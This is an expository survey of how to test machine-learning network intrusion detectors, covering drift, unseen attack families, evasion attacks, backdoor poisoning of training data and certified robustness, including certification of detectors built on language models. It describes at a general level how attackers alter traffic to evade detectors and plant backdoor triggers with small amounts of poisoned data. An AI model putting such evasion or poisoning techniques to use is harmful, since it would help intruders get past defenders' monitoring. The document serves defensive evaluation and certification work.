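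Drift can be measurable within a week. Zaro trained three detectors on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic in CIC-IDS2017, which covers five days, and tested them on the rest. Zaro set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%, but on the later benign flows the rate was 1.4% for XGBoost and 1.6% for both the random forest and a small convolutional neural network (1D-CNN). For a company with 10 million flows a day, the increase from 1% to 1.6% would add about 60,000 false alarms a day.

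Detection of known attacks held up better, at 99.5% for the random forest, 99.8% for XGBoost and 96.2% for the 1D-CNN. This was an easy test, because most attacks ran only once and the later flows often belonged to the same attack as the earlier ones. Good results on the last third of an attack are weak evidence that a system will detect next month's attacks. The certificate should therefore give the dates of the training and test traffic, and someone has to decide when a new assessment is due.

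### Zaro's test with unseen attack families

To isolate the effect of a new attack, Zaro kept the same network, features and method of setting the threshold, and removed one attack family at a time from the training data. The experiment used the corrected CIC-IDS2017 dataset and six attack families. Zaro trained each model on 80,000 benign flows and up to 15,000 flows per attack family, and tested it on 40,000 benign flows and up to 5,000 per family. Zaro repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which changed the choice of flows and the models' starting values.

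For comparison, Zaro altered flows from known attacks in several ways, including by repeatedly querying the detector to find a change that lowers its score. The second column of figures gives the lowest detection rate under any of these methods when changes at most roughly double a typical feature.

| Model | Known attacks | Altered known attacks | Held-out families (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
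| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The gap between the last two columns runs from 24 to 72 percentage points, and it was positive for every model with every seed. The averages conceal large differences between families:

| Held-out family | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
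| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attack | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |

The last two rows rest on 221 and 32 test flows per seed, and Zaro draws no conclusions from them.

Even some of the better-supported figures are misleading averages. The random forest detected 81–85% of port-scan flows with two of the seeds and 23–26% with the other three, so none of the five models was close to the 48% average. The FT-Transformer detected 88% of botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. A vendor could train the same design twice on the same recordings and get one model that detects a new attack and another that misses it. The assessor should ask for the results of several training runs and publish them all.

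Across the held-out families, XGBoost ranked flows slightly better than the random forest, with an average AUC of 0.966 against 0.963, but it detected about half as many flows at this threshold. Zaro also tried models that raise an alert when they are unsure that a flow is benign. This raised XGBoost's average detection rate from 40.2% to 52.7% but lowered the random forest's from 76.2% to 67.0%.

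The gap appeared again on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where Zaro tested three of the models with three seeds. Average detection of held-out families was 83.3% for the random forest, 71.0% for XGBoost and 28.5% for the 1D-CNN, compared with at least 96% for altered known attacks. Detection of some families differed greatly between the two datasets. For example, XGBoost caught 4% of unseen password guessing in the 2017 data and 100% in the 2018 data.

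Both datasets come from the same institute. The neural networks were small and trained with only ten passes through the data, so larger ones might do better. Zaro also did not try training methods designed to help a model generalise, and these might narrow the gap. A 1% false-positive rate is high for a busy network, and a stricter threshold could only lower the detection rates for unseen attacks.

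### Why resistance to small changes says little about new attacks

Testing a detector on an altered attack is not a reliable substitute for testing it on a new one. A detector that still recognises password guessing after an attacker has changed the timing and packet sizes may not have learned anything general about attacks.

An example shows the flaw in this reasoning. Suppose a password-guessing connection lasts 8.2 seconds, with 24 packets out and 22 back. Under Zaro's limit, an attacker could vary the outgoing packets between about 12 and 47 and the duration between about 4 and 16 seconds, but the server's replies would stay the same. A typical port-scan probe has one packet out and one back and lasts a fraction of a millisecond. No permitted change turns the password-guessing flow into the probe, so a detector can classify every flow near the password-guessing one correctly and still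 classify the probe as benign.

Mixtures of known attacks have the same weakness. Zaro created artificial attacks by averaging pairs of flows from different families, but a real new attack may not lie between two known ones. The random forest detected 94.8% of these mixtures and the 1D-CNN 90.8%, both far higher than their detection rates for real unseen families.

Robustness might still be useful for ranking detectors, even if it overstates what they will catch. In Zaro's data, the tree-based models did better than the neural networks on both robustness and detection of unseen attacks. But robustness did not predict which model within each pair would catch more unseen attacks. The random forest and XGBoost were equally robust, but the random forest caught nearly twice as many, and the FT-Transformer was more robust than the 1D-CNN but did slightly worse on unseen attacks. With only four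 models, the overall correlation could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21).

Hakim and colleagues found no relation between a model's robustness to altered flows and its performance on other networks. Two of their neural networks did comparatively well on Gotham, but their accuracy fell from about 94% to 6% when an attacker could alter the flows. This is only tentative evidence, because the study altered 100 flows once per model and did not test unseen attack families.

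### The optimist's reply

Learned detectors may do better on new attacks than Zaro's averages suggest. Zaro cites a 2021 study by Sarhan and colleagues in which detectors caught most of the attack classes held out of their training but failed on certain groups whose features differed markedly from those of known attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues found that a system trained on ToN-IoT, which contains no botnets, reached an F1 of 0.82 on botnet traffic from other networks. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, both of Zaro's tree-based models caught at least 94% of flows in four of the six held-out families.

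No single percentage can represent detection of "unseen attacks", because the result also depends on how the attack families are averaged. Zaro gave each family equal weight, so 32 web-attack flows counted as much as 5,000 denial-of-service flows. Weighting by the number of flows instead raises the random forest's detection rate from 76% to 85% and XGBoost's from 40% to 70%. This weighting is not obviously better, because it favours floods, which are easy to spot and produce huge numbers of flows.

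The detection rate might also be higher if counted by scan instead of by flow. The 10% of unseen port-scan flows that XGBoost flagged could come from every scan or from only a few. Zaro's results don't show which, but an assessor could find out by recording which scan each flow came from.

Learned detectors can detect some new attacks. The evidence suggests that they catch nearly all attacks of some kinds and almost none of others, but a buyer who reads "detects 76% of unknown attacks" will expect them to catch about three in four of any kind. It would be more honest to publish the result for each held-out family, without an average.

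### Whether AI-assisted attacks change the test

Attackers' use of AI could make recorded attacks a poor guide to current ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", but that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and larger in scale (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Earlier that month, the agency's head, Richard Horne, attributed the risk to old vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

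If that is right, tests on known attack types remain relevant, but an attack on a familiar weakness can still produce unfamiliar traffic. Many flow features measure duration, packet rates and the gaps between packets, so their values change when an attacker carries out the same technique faster or more slowly.

Zaro's results suggest that this may do limited damage. When Zaro changed the features of known attacks in random directions, by up to about a factor of five for a typical feature, the 1D-CNN still detected 96.7% of them and the other models detected more. When a search chose changes of the same size to fool the 1D-CNN, its detection rate fell to 18.7%. Merely speeding up an attack is probably closer to the random changes, though it shifts many features together and not at random. AI agents that probe a detector and adjust their traffic would be closer to the search.

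More attacks would also increase the share of alerts that are real. For the company with 100 malicious flows a day and a 1% false-positive rate, ten times as many attacks would raise that share from about 0.1% to 1%. Analysts would get the same number of false alarms but have ten times as many real attacks to find among them.

The NCSC's finding has two weaknesses as a forecast. It describes attacks that somebody noticed, and a new technique would be more likely to go unnoticed. It may also become outdated quickly. In December the agency warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

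An assessor could run Artex, which the NCSC named as the attack framework currently receiving the most attention, against a test network and compare its flows with those from older tools. This would show whether a detector's results on the older tools still hold.

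## Tests against attackers who adapt their traffic

An attacker may study a detector and change malicious traffic until the alerts stop. Published tests of these evasion attacks have produced very different results. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tiny changes cut a random forest's accuracy from 99.98% to 27%, whereas Zaro found that almost no permitted change could get an attack past a random forest. The two studies used different data and gave the attacker very different powers.

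### What an adversarial test has to state

If an assessor wants to know whether the attacker who guesses SSH passwords could get past a detector, the test report should state five things, illustrated here with invented examples.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Knows most of the features but not the model |
| Queries | Can try 1,000 flows and see only whether each raises an alert |
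| Features the attacker can change | Sizes and timing of outgoing packets, but not the server's replies |
| Perturbation budget | No feature may more than double or halve |
| What keeps the attack working | The server still receives and checks every password |

In a white-box test, the attacker knows the whole model. In a black-box test, the attacker can't look inside the model but may be able to query it. A query that returns the model's score is much more useful than one that returns only "alert" or "no alert", because the score shows whether a change has brought the traffic closer to evading detection. An attacker who can't query the detector can still try a transfer attack, which means training a substitute model, finding changes that evade it and hoping that they also evade the real detector. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection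 Systems* (2023) calls attacks that need no queries the most practical kind.

A test that lets the attacker change every feature will make any detector look weak, because real attackers control only some of them. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) sorts features by how much control the attacker has. An attacker directly controls the number of packets sent, can influence some statistics by repeating behaviour over many flows, and has no control over features that the remote machine or the network determines.

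### What attackers can realistically find out

In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) considered an attacker who already controls a computer on the victim's network. They asked how easily this attacker could obtain the training data, the list of features, the model and feedback from the detector.

The training data and the model are the hardest for an attacker to reach, because they sit on well-protected machines or with the vendor. The features are easier to work out, since detectors tend to use similar ones and an expert can guess many of them. Attackers get little feedback because alerts go to the security staff, and every query sends more suspicious traffic through the network. The most realistic attacker therefore changes real traffic with partial knowledge of the features, no feedback and no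 access to the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed attacks published up to March 2021, and few of them fit this description.

An important exception for certification is that anyone can buy a commercial product and query it without limit in a private laboratory. Apruzzese and colleagues think that only skilled and highly motivated attackers would do this, because they would have to learn which product the victim uses and imitate the victim's network and settings. But certified products are normally on sale, and many of their buyers are targets worth that effort.

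*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) assumes an attacker with perfect knowledge, on the principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy. This assumption is better for estimating the worst case, while assuming a more limited attacker gives a better estimate of everyday risk. An assessor with access to the product can test against both kinds of attacker and report a figure for each.

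### From altered features to real traffic

Most tests change the model's input numbers directly, in what researchers call feature space. An attacker has to change packets and programs, which researchers call the problem space, and some combinations of input numbers don't match any possible packets.

Suppose the 24 outgoing packets in the SSH flow have a mean size of 100 bytes and a maximum of 140 bytes. A search that treats the features as independent might raise the mean to 190 bytes and leave the maximum at 140, which is impossible because a mean cannot exceed the maximum. If the model classifies the altered flow as benign, the tester records an evasion that no attacker could carry out, and the robustness score is too low.

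The tester could cap the mean at 140 bytes. Every packet would then have to be exactly 140 bytes, so the minimum would rise to 140, the variation would drop to zero and the total would become 3,360 bytes. Pierazzi and colleagues call these resulting changes side-effect features. If *x* is the original set of features, δ the change the attacker wanted and η the side effects, the model receives *x* + δ + η. The side effects may help the attacker or expose the attack, and usually no one can calculate them in advance.

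Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a realistic attack, which the SSH example can illustrate:

- The attacker has the means to make the change. A password-guessing program can delay its own packets but can't edit the server's replies.
- The attack still does what it did before. The server has to receive and check the passwords.
- The result looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
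- The change survives any processing that takes place before the model sees the data, such as the removal of duplicate packets.

They also prove that a realistic attack can exist only if some permitted change to the features fools the model, and that one must exist if the attacker can also turn every permitted change into a valid change to the real object. Images come close to meeting this second condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately, but flows do not because their features depend on one another.

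A successful attack in feature space is therefore only a warning. A complete search that finds no such attack is stronger evidence, because it also rules out real attacks within the permitted changes. It does not rule out attacks beyond those changes, so a feature-space score can be too optimistic. For example, if the permitted changes let the duration at most double, the test does not cover an attacker who spreads the same guesses over an afternoon or divides them among many connections.

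Zaro checked altered flows against eight arithmetic rules that all the unaltered test flows obeyed, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration. Depending on the method and budget, 74–93% of the altered flows broke at least one rule. When Zaro enforced the rules and repeated most of the attacks, the lowest detection rate at realistic budgets rose from 90.9% to 94.3% for the 1D-CNN and fell from 94.6% to 93.2% for the FT-Transformer, so the impossible flows had not biased the scores in one direction. Obeying the eight rules still doesn't prove that matching packets exist.

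The effect was much larger in Bunzel and Siwakoti's *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026). They used a published method that changes the gaps between packets to fool an anomaly detector. The altered data fooled the detector while in memory, but when they saved the data as packet recordings and read it back, the anomaly scores returned almost to their original values. Saving undid much of the fine adjustment because recorded timestamps must be whole microseconds and move forward in time.

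Some recent studies acknowledge this limit. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) excludes negative byte counts and fractional packets but does not guarantee that an attacker could produce the remaining flows. Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, calls such results a "model-space vulnerability".

Realistic attacks are possible. Pierazzi and colleagues built one for Android malware, using a collection of 170,000 apps. Their program automatically produced thousands of altered malicious apps that evaded a leading detector and a hardened version of it, typically in minutes per app. The success rate may not carry over to network traffic, because attackers can add unused code to an app more freely than they can change the traffic they exchange with someone else's server.

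### A simple attack on UNSW-NB15

Flawed test data can make an adversarial test misleading even when the threat model is reasonable. Flood and colleagues showed this with AJSMA, a published white-box attack that uses a model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in each feature. AJSMA also applies rules about which feature values can occur together. Its developers had tested it on UNSW-NB15, the dataset in which protocol and time-to-live values reveal which traffic is malicious.

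Flood and colleagues used a much simpler method that required no gradients or other knowledge of the model. They relabelled every attack flow as UDP (a protocol that sends data without first opening a connection), adjusted the related timing features, and set the time-to-live values to match benign traffic.

| Model under attack | AJSMA's success rate | Simple attack's success rate |
|---|---|---|
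| The neural network whose gradients AJSMA used | 100% | 100% |
| Other neural networks | 79% | 100% |
| Decision tree | 17% | 100% |

The comparison is inexact because the simple attack uses no gradients and so could not follow AJSMA's original procedure. The simple attack is also partly unrealistic, because switching to UDP would break an attack on a service that runs over TCP, such as SSH. But AJSMA's rules allowed the switch, so the simple attack was valid by the standard of the original test.

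AJSMA may still be the better attack on other data, but no one can tell whether it is on UNSW-NB15, where a trivial change already fools every model. This also makes a low robustness score on the dataset hard to interpret, because the score may only reflect the model's reliance on the test bed's mix of operating systems. A model trained on the buyer's network would not rely on that mix.

Flawed data can also make a detector look too robust. In CIC-IDS2017, the size of the server's reply reveals denial-of-service attacks. If a test forbids changes to the server's replies, a model that relies on this size will withstand every permitted change, even though an attacker could defeat it by requesting a different page. Zaro suggests, without having checked, that the tree-based models were so robust because many of their decisions use features the attacker was not allowed to change. If so, some of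 their robustness may come from the dataset.

An assessor can look for such shortcuts before running any sophisticated attack. Flood and colleagues recommend making simple, unguided changes to a model's most important features. On web attacks in the ISCX 2012 dataset, small changes to the number of bytes sent and received quickly ruined a random forest's near-perfect F1 score.

### Two evaluations from 2026

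*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, published in June, compared three models on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.23 million flows from smart devices. It used two standard gradient attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction increases the model's error:

*x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

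Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps (40 in this study) and keeps each feature within ε of its original value. Random forests have no gradients, so the study tested the forest on flows altered to fool one of the neural networks. The table gives accuracy over all 12 traffic classes.

| Attack | ε | "CNN" | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
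| FGSM | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

(The LSTM is a type of neural network designed for sequences. The "CNN" is in fact an ordinary fully connected network.)

The study concludes that random forests are brittle and recommends CNNs for real deployments. Its threat model can't support this advice, because the attacks could change all 30 features, including the server's replies, the flow's identifier and its timestamp. Timestamps are a particular concern because laboratory attacks take place at set times. When Flood and colleagues removed them from a test on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, one published method's F1 for SSH password guessing fell from 0.87 to 0.12. The random forest may have learned when the attacks happened, in which case a small change to the timestamp could be enough to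 make it misclassify traffic.

Even the smallest budget, an ε of 0.01, may be large for some features. It allows a change of a hundredth of a feature's standard deviation. If packet counts had a standard deviation of 2,000, the change could be 20 packets, enough to turn a one-packet probe into a flow with −19 packets. The study did not exclude such values and acknowledges that its attacks produce "broken network packet samples".

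Accuracy is also the wrong measure here, because it counts a port scan mistaken for another type of scan as an error even though the model still raises an alert. The random forest does appear to have missed attacks, since a model that labeled every flow benign would have almost exactly the same accuracy and F1. The published averages don't show how many attacks the neural networks missed.

The September evaluation, Alatawi's *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), is broader. It used 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, which combines several datasets. Alatawi ran eight attack methods against one neural network, then tested the altered flows on 15 models, including that network. The average detection rate was 87% on the original attacks alone and 67% on a test set containing both original and altered attacks.

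On average, 41% of altered flows evaded the undefended models according to the paper's abstract, and 56% according to its main text. The detection rates and sample sizes imply about 56%. The attack methods PGD, FGSM and DeepFool transferred best, with median success rates of 82–88%.

LightGBM, a tree-based model, was the most robust of the 15 models. But its published scores imply that it flagged roughly 6% of benign flows, compared with about 1% for the random forest. The ranking would be fairer if every model had the same false-positive rate.

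Alatawi then trained an ensemble of LightGBM models on altered flows, treating them as a separate class. Only 3% of altered flows evaded this defence. Seven of the eight methods failed completely, and the eighth succeeded 27% of the time.

The transfer setting is more realistic than white-box access, but the substitute network was trained on the same data as its targets, and few attackers could obtain that data. The paper also gives no perturbation budget, so readers can't tell whether the changes were small. Like the June study, it altered features rather than packets, as Alatawi acknowledges.

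The 3% is the least reliable figure. The defence's training and test flows came from the same eight methods, applied to the same substitute network. A second classifier could identify which method had altered a flow with 97% accuracy, so the methods seem to leave recognisable traces. The ensemble may have learned those traces instead of becoming harder to fool. No attack in the study targeted the defended ensemble itself.

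### Attacks that the tester did not try

A detector's worst-case robustness is its detection rate when the attacker makes the best permitted change to every flow. A tester can try only some of the permitted changes. If the detector catches 95% of the altered flows, the worst case may be 95% or far lower, but not higher, because the tester has already found changes that evade detection for the other 5%. The measured rate is therefore an upper bound, apart from sampling error, and testing more flows won't bring it closer to the worst case.

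The difference can be enormous. Zaro attacked the 1D-CNN in several ways with the same large budget, about a factor of five for a typical feature:

| How Zaro chose the changes | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 96.7% |
| To fool a substitute model (PGD) | 75.8% |
| With the model's own gradients (PGD) | 22.0% |
| By querying the model's scores | 18.7% |

A laboratory that had tried only the transfer attack would have reported 76%. Vendors have an incentive to stop after that test, which is a good argument for having an independent tester try to break the product. The tester should also check that the attacks work, for example by confirming that they fool an undefended model.

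Testers should adapt their attacks to each defence. Bunzel and Siwakoti built two add-on detectors that look for tampering with packet timing, which flagged 99.7% and 98.6% of altered samples. But they assumed that the attacker did not know about the detectors, and they accept that one who did could change other packet fields or optimise the timing against them. A certificate should not rely on such detection rates until a tester has tried these attacks.

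Attacks also have to suit the type of model. Zaro's query method tries only the two ends of each feature's permitted range, and a tree-based model might make a mistake somewhere in between. Zaro therefore added a search that reads the thresholds from the trees and tries values on either side of them. The search hardly lowered the detection rate of either tree-based model.

For these models, a tester can go further and search exactly. A tree changes its vote only when a feature crosses one of its thresholds, so a set of trees divides the permitted changes into a finite number of regions, each with a constant score. A solver can rule out whole groups of regions until it either finds an evasion or shows that none exists. At the large budget, this put the random forest's worst-case detection rate on the sampled flows between 98.8% and 99.3%. The range remains because the solver left some flows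 undecided. It is still a far stronger result than "no attack succeeded". (Similar proofs for neural networks are harder to obtain.)

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with the data used to train the detector. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants malicious flows that share an unusual feature value, the trigger, and labels them benign. The model learns to associate the trigger with benign traffic and later misses any attack that carries it.

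Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors in a neural network trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Altering as little as 0.001% of the training data was enough to plant one, or 100 flows in a set of 10 million. Triggers based on packet timing worked best. The model's scores on ordinary test data hardly changed, because those data don't contain the trigger. A detector could therefore pass every test of its error rates on ordinary data and still have a backdoor.

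Researchers disagree about how easily an attacker could poison the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues consider reliable access to that data unrealistic in most cases. An intruder can send traffic to a product but can't be sure that the product will later be retrained on it. But *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) points out that an attacker could upload a poisoned dataset to a public site or bribe an outside company that labels data. In *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025), the attacker had to contribute only 1% of the data or less, in the form of altered benign traffic. The danger is therefore greatest for vendors that train on public datasets or pool their customers' traffic.

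Backdoors are difficult to find. Spelter and colleagues looked for them by changing one feature at a time and measuring how easily this made attacks look benign. Clean models are also sensitive to some features, so the raw results were misleading. In one test, the poisoned feature ranked only 21st. The team then trained a comparison model on a small set of trusted data and looked for features on which the tested model and the comparison model differed. This moved the poisoned feature to first place. In another test, the poisoned feature ranked second, behind an unpoisoned one.

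This method requires data that the assessor can trust, and it has been shown to work only on backdoors that the researchers planted. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence, but it was the reason the training data passed in the malware-detector trial by Anisetti and colleagues. An assessor should also ask for records showing where the training data came from, who could alter it and who labelled it. If the product continues to learn after installation, the same questions apply to the data it learns from on the customer's network.

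## Mathematical guarantees for individual models

A robustness guarantee covers every change to an input within a stated region, including changes that an adversarial test might miss. Researchers obtain such guarantees for detectors mainly by randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over the model's predictions on noisy copies of each flow, or by formal verification, in which a solver analyses the model itself.

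### Randomised smoothing step by step

Suppose a detector flags the SSH password-guessing flow, and an assessor wants to know how far an attacker could alter its features before the alert disappears. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard method in 2019. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, applies it to traffic. With two classes, attack and benign, it works like this:

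1. Scale the features so that their sizes are comparable.
2. Make some copies of the flow, perhaps 100, and add random noise to every feature of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
3. Run the model on the copies and take the majority answer, here "attack".
4. Make a larger set of fresh copies, such as 1,000, and count how many the model calls an attack.
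5. From this count, calculate a lower bound *p* on the share of all possible noisy copies that the model would call an attack.
6. If *p* is above ½, the majority answer stays the same for every alteration shorter than *R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*). If not, the method abstains and gives no guarantee.

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point, in standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, below which a share *p* of the area under the curve lies. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the features. Step 5 uses the same exact binomial bound that is used in testing error rates, but usually with a stricter error probability, α = 0.001.

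With σ = 0.25 and 1,000 copies that all get the answer "attack", *p* is 0.001^(1/1000), or 0.993. Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46, so *R* is about 0.62. If only 900 of the copies get that answer, *p* drops to about 0.87 and *R* to 0.28. *R* grows slowly as copies are added. Even when all the copies get the same answer, *R* is 0.46 with 200 copies and 0.80 with 10,000.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Altering the flow moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. For a given share *p* of copies classified as attacks, the alteration does most damage if the copies classified as benign all lie beyond a flat boundary and the flow moves straight towards it. This boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*) from the centre of the cloud. Until the centre crosses it, more than half of the cloud remains on the attack side, so the majority vote is still "attack".

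The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a vendor that certifies the vote in the laboratory but ships the model without it, perhaps because voting is slow, is selling a detector with no guarantee. Each bound also has up to a 0.1% chance of being too high, which is negligible for one flow but could affect up to 10,000 flows a day out of 10 million.

### From a radius to packets and milliseconds

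A radius of 0.62 means nothing to a buyer until someone converts it back into traffic. Suppose the vendor divided each feature by its standard deviation, which was 50 for the number of outgoing packets and 400 milliseconds for the average gap between packets. (These numbers are invented.) The guarantee then allows the following changes:

| How the attacker uses the radius | Outgoing packets | Average gap |
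|---|---|---|
| Changes only this feature | 31 | 246 ms |
| Changes 14 features equally | 8 | 66 ms |

The two entries in the first row are alternatives. An attacker who adds 31 packets has used up the whole radius and can't also add 246 milliseconds.

The conversion depends on the scaling. If the vendor instead scaled each feature from 0 to 1, and the largest training flow had 200,000 outgoing packets, the same 0.62 would be about 123,000 packets. The noise would have a standard deviation of 50,000 packets, far more than the 24 packets in the SSH flow. A detector whose votes were still unanimous would almost certainly not be using the packet count.

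Papers don't always make clear how features are scaled. In one passage, Li calculates the size of one packet from each feature's minimum and maximum, but another passage describes a program that divides by the standard deviation. Readers therefore can't convert the published radii into packets with any confidence. A certificate should give the limits in packets, bytes and milliseconds.

### Different noise for different features

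Adding the same amount of noise to every input suits images, where every input is the brightness of a pixel. A network flow mixes durations, counts and yes-or-no flags, and a detector may be sensitive to one of them and barely affected by another. With equal noise, the feature the detector is most sensitive to limits the certified radius for all of them.

*BARS* addresses this by learning a separate noise level *w* for each feature. A search first adjusts the relative levels so that the noisy copies fall close to the boundary between the model's answers, then scales all the levels together to maximize the average radius. The guaranteed region is an ellipsoid, wide in some directions and narrow in others. The guarantee covers any combination of changes for which the square root of the sum of (δ/*w*)² over all features is below the usual radius, where δ is the change to each feature.

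*BARS* tested a linear version, which only stretches the noise, and a non-linear version, which also changes the shape of the bell curve. The table gives average radii for ACID, a neural network that sorts flows into known classes, on four classes from CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

| Traffic | Equal noise | Linear version | Non-linear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.312 | 0.395 | 0.484 |
| FTP password guessing | 0.111 | 0.134 | 0.151 |
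| Distributed denial of service | 0.141 | 0.162 | 0.186 |
| Botnet | 0.342 | 0.407 | 0.511 |

Certification required only modest computing time. With 10,000 noisy copies per flow, the linear version certified 10,000 benign flows in 30 seconds on one graphics card. At that speed, certifying the company's 10 million daily flows would take about eight hours. On Kitsune, an anomaly detector, the linear version took 14 seconds for 1,000 samples, while α-CROWN, a method that analyses the neural network directly, took almost four hours.

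The improvement is real, but the averages overstate it. Each average is calculated from the largest change permitted to each feature separately, and an attacker can't make all those changes together and stay within the region. The search can also increase the average radius by raising the noise on a feature the model ignores. However large that noise is, it doesn't change any votes or make the detector harder to evade.

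The non-linear version has a more serious weakness. Its theorem compares the original flow under one kind of noise with the altered flow under another, and the second kind depends on the alteration. A detector in use can't apply that noise because the attacker's alteration is unknown. The linear version has the ordinary guarantee, so an assessor should prefer its numbers, even though they are smaller.

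A guarantee may also cover only some of a detector's classifications. For Kitsune, *BARS* certifies only samples that the detector classifies as normal, on the grounds that the others lie far from the decision boundary. The result shows how well the detector resists false alarms from small fluctuations in benign traffic, but not whether an attacker could make an attack look normal.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024) enlarged the region in *MARS* by also using the gradient of the vote, which measures how quickly the result changes as the flow's features change. On ACID and a second detector, the average radius grew by less than 8% over *BARS* in every class but one, where it grew by 94%. The more useful finding for an assessor is that ACID was most sensitive to the gaps between packets and least sensitive to the lengths of outgoing packets. An adversarial test of such a detector should therefore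 try delaying packets before it tries padding them.

### Inserted packets

A guarantee for noise on existing features does not cover an attacker who inserts packets. Suppose a detector reads packet sizes in order, and a flow begins 60, 52, 1,500, 52. If the attacker inserts a 40-byte packet after the first, the flow then begins 60, 40, 52, 1,500. The third size falls by 1,448 bytes and the fourth rises by the same amount, although the attacker added only 40 bytes. A guarantee that holds when each size varies by up to 100 bytes does not cover this change.

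Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertTA*, extended smoothing to such attacks. Their noisy copies include padding, delays and inserted dummy packets, and they derive a region that covers combinations of these changes. They tested six detectors on two datasets against three attack methods. Some detectors used flow statistics, and others used raw packet sequences or bytes. They report much stronger guarantees than *BARS* with very little loss of performance on unaltered traffic.

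This is closer to what a certificate needs, because a buyer can understand a limit on added bytes, added delay and inserted packets. It also takes a lot of computing to check. Yan and colleagues ran their experiments on a server with three graphics cards, and estimate that repeating them all could take several weeks. Their shorter demonstration, with one detector and one dataset, takes about 11 hours of computing even with some of the trained models supplied.

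They also combined the certified detectors with anomaly detectors, presumably because small changes keep an attack inside the guaranteed region and large changes make its traffic look abnormal. The combination kept defence rates consistently high in tests as the attacks grew stronger, but the proof covers only changes inside the guaranteed region.

### Detectors built on language models

Some recent detectors write a flow's features as text and ask a language model to classify the flow. In July 2026 Li tried to certify two of them, built on the open models LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Li added noise only to features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as the destination port, the number of outgoing packets and the TCP flags.

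Smoothing worked badly on models with ordinary training because a little noise in the prompt could change their answers. Li therefore retrained them with two noisy copies of each training flow. On the smart-device dataset, RT-IoT2022, certified accuracy (the share of test flows with a correct answer and a large enough radius) was at most 10% with two copies and about 70% with four. But the same increase lowered LLaMA3's result on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from 76% to 61%, so a vendor would have to tune the training for each network.

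The table shows certified accuracy with σ = 0.25. The last column uses a radius of 0.05 × √14 ≈ 0.19, which is large enough for all 14 controllable features to change by 0.05 at once.

| Dataset | Model | Ordinary training, radius 0.05 | Noise training, radius 0.05 | Noise training, all features by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | LLaMA3 | 21% | 76% | 69% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Qwen3 | 14% | 68% | 55% |
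| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3 | 33% | 82% | 65% |
| HIKARI-2021 | Qwen3 | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 (four noisy copies) | LLaMA3 | – | 76% | 66% |
| RT-IoT2022 (four noisy copies) | Qwen3 | – | 69% | 65% |

These results come from 120 to 168 flows per dataset, with at most 40 in each class. The 69% in the first row has a 95% lower bound of roughly 63%, even if the flows are independent. Averages over classes also don't show low accuracy in individual classes. On the smart-device data, certified accuracy ranged from 18% to 100% across attack classes.

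Restricting the noise to features that the attacker controls gave no consistent numerical advantage. Li took models trained with noise on all features and certified them on different sets of features. The average was 72% on random sets the same size as the attacker's, against 70% on the attacker's features. Choosing the attacker's features is still useful because the resulting guarantee concerns changes an attacker might make.

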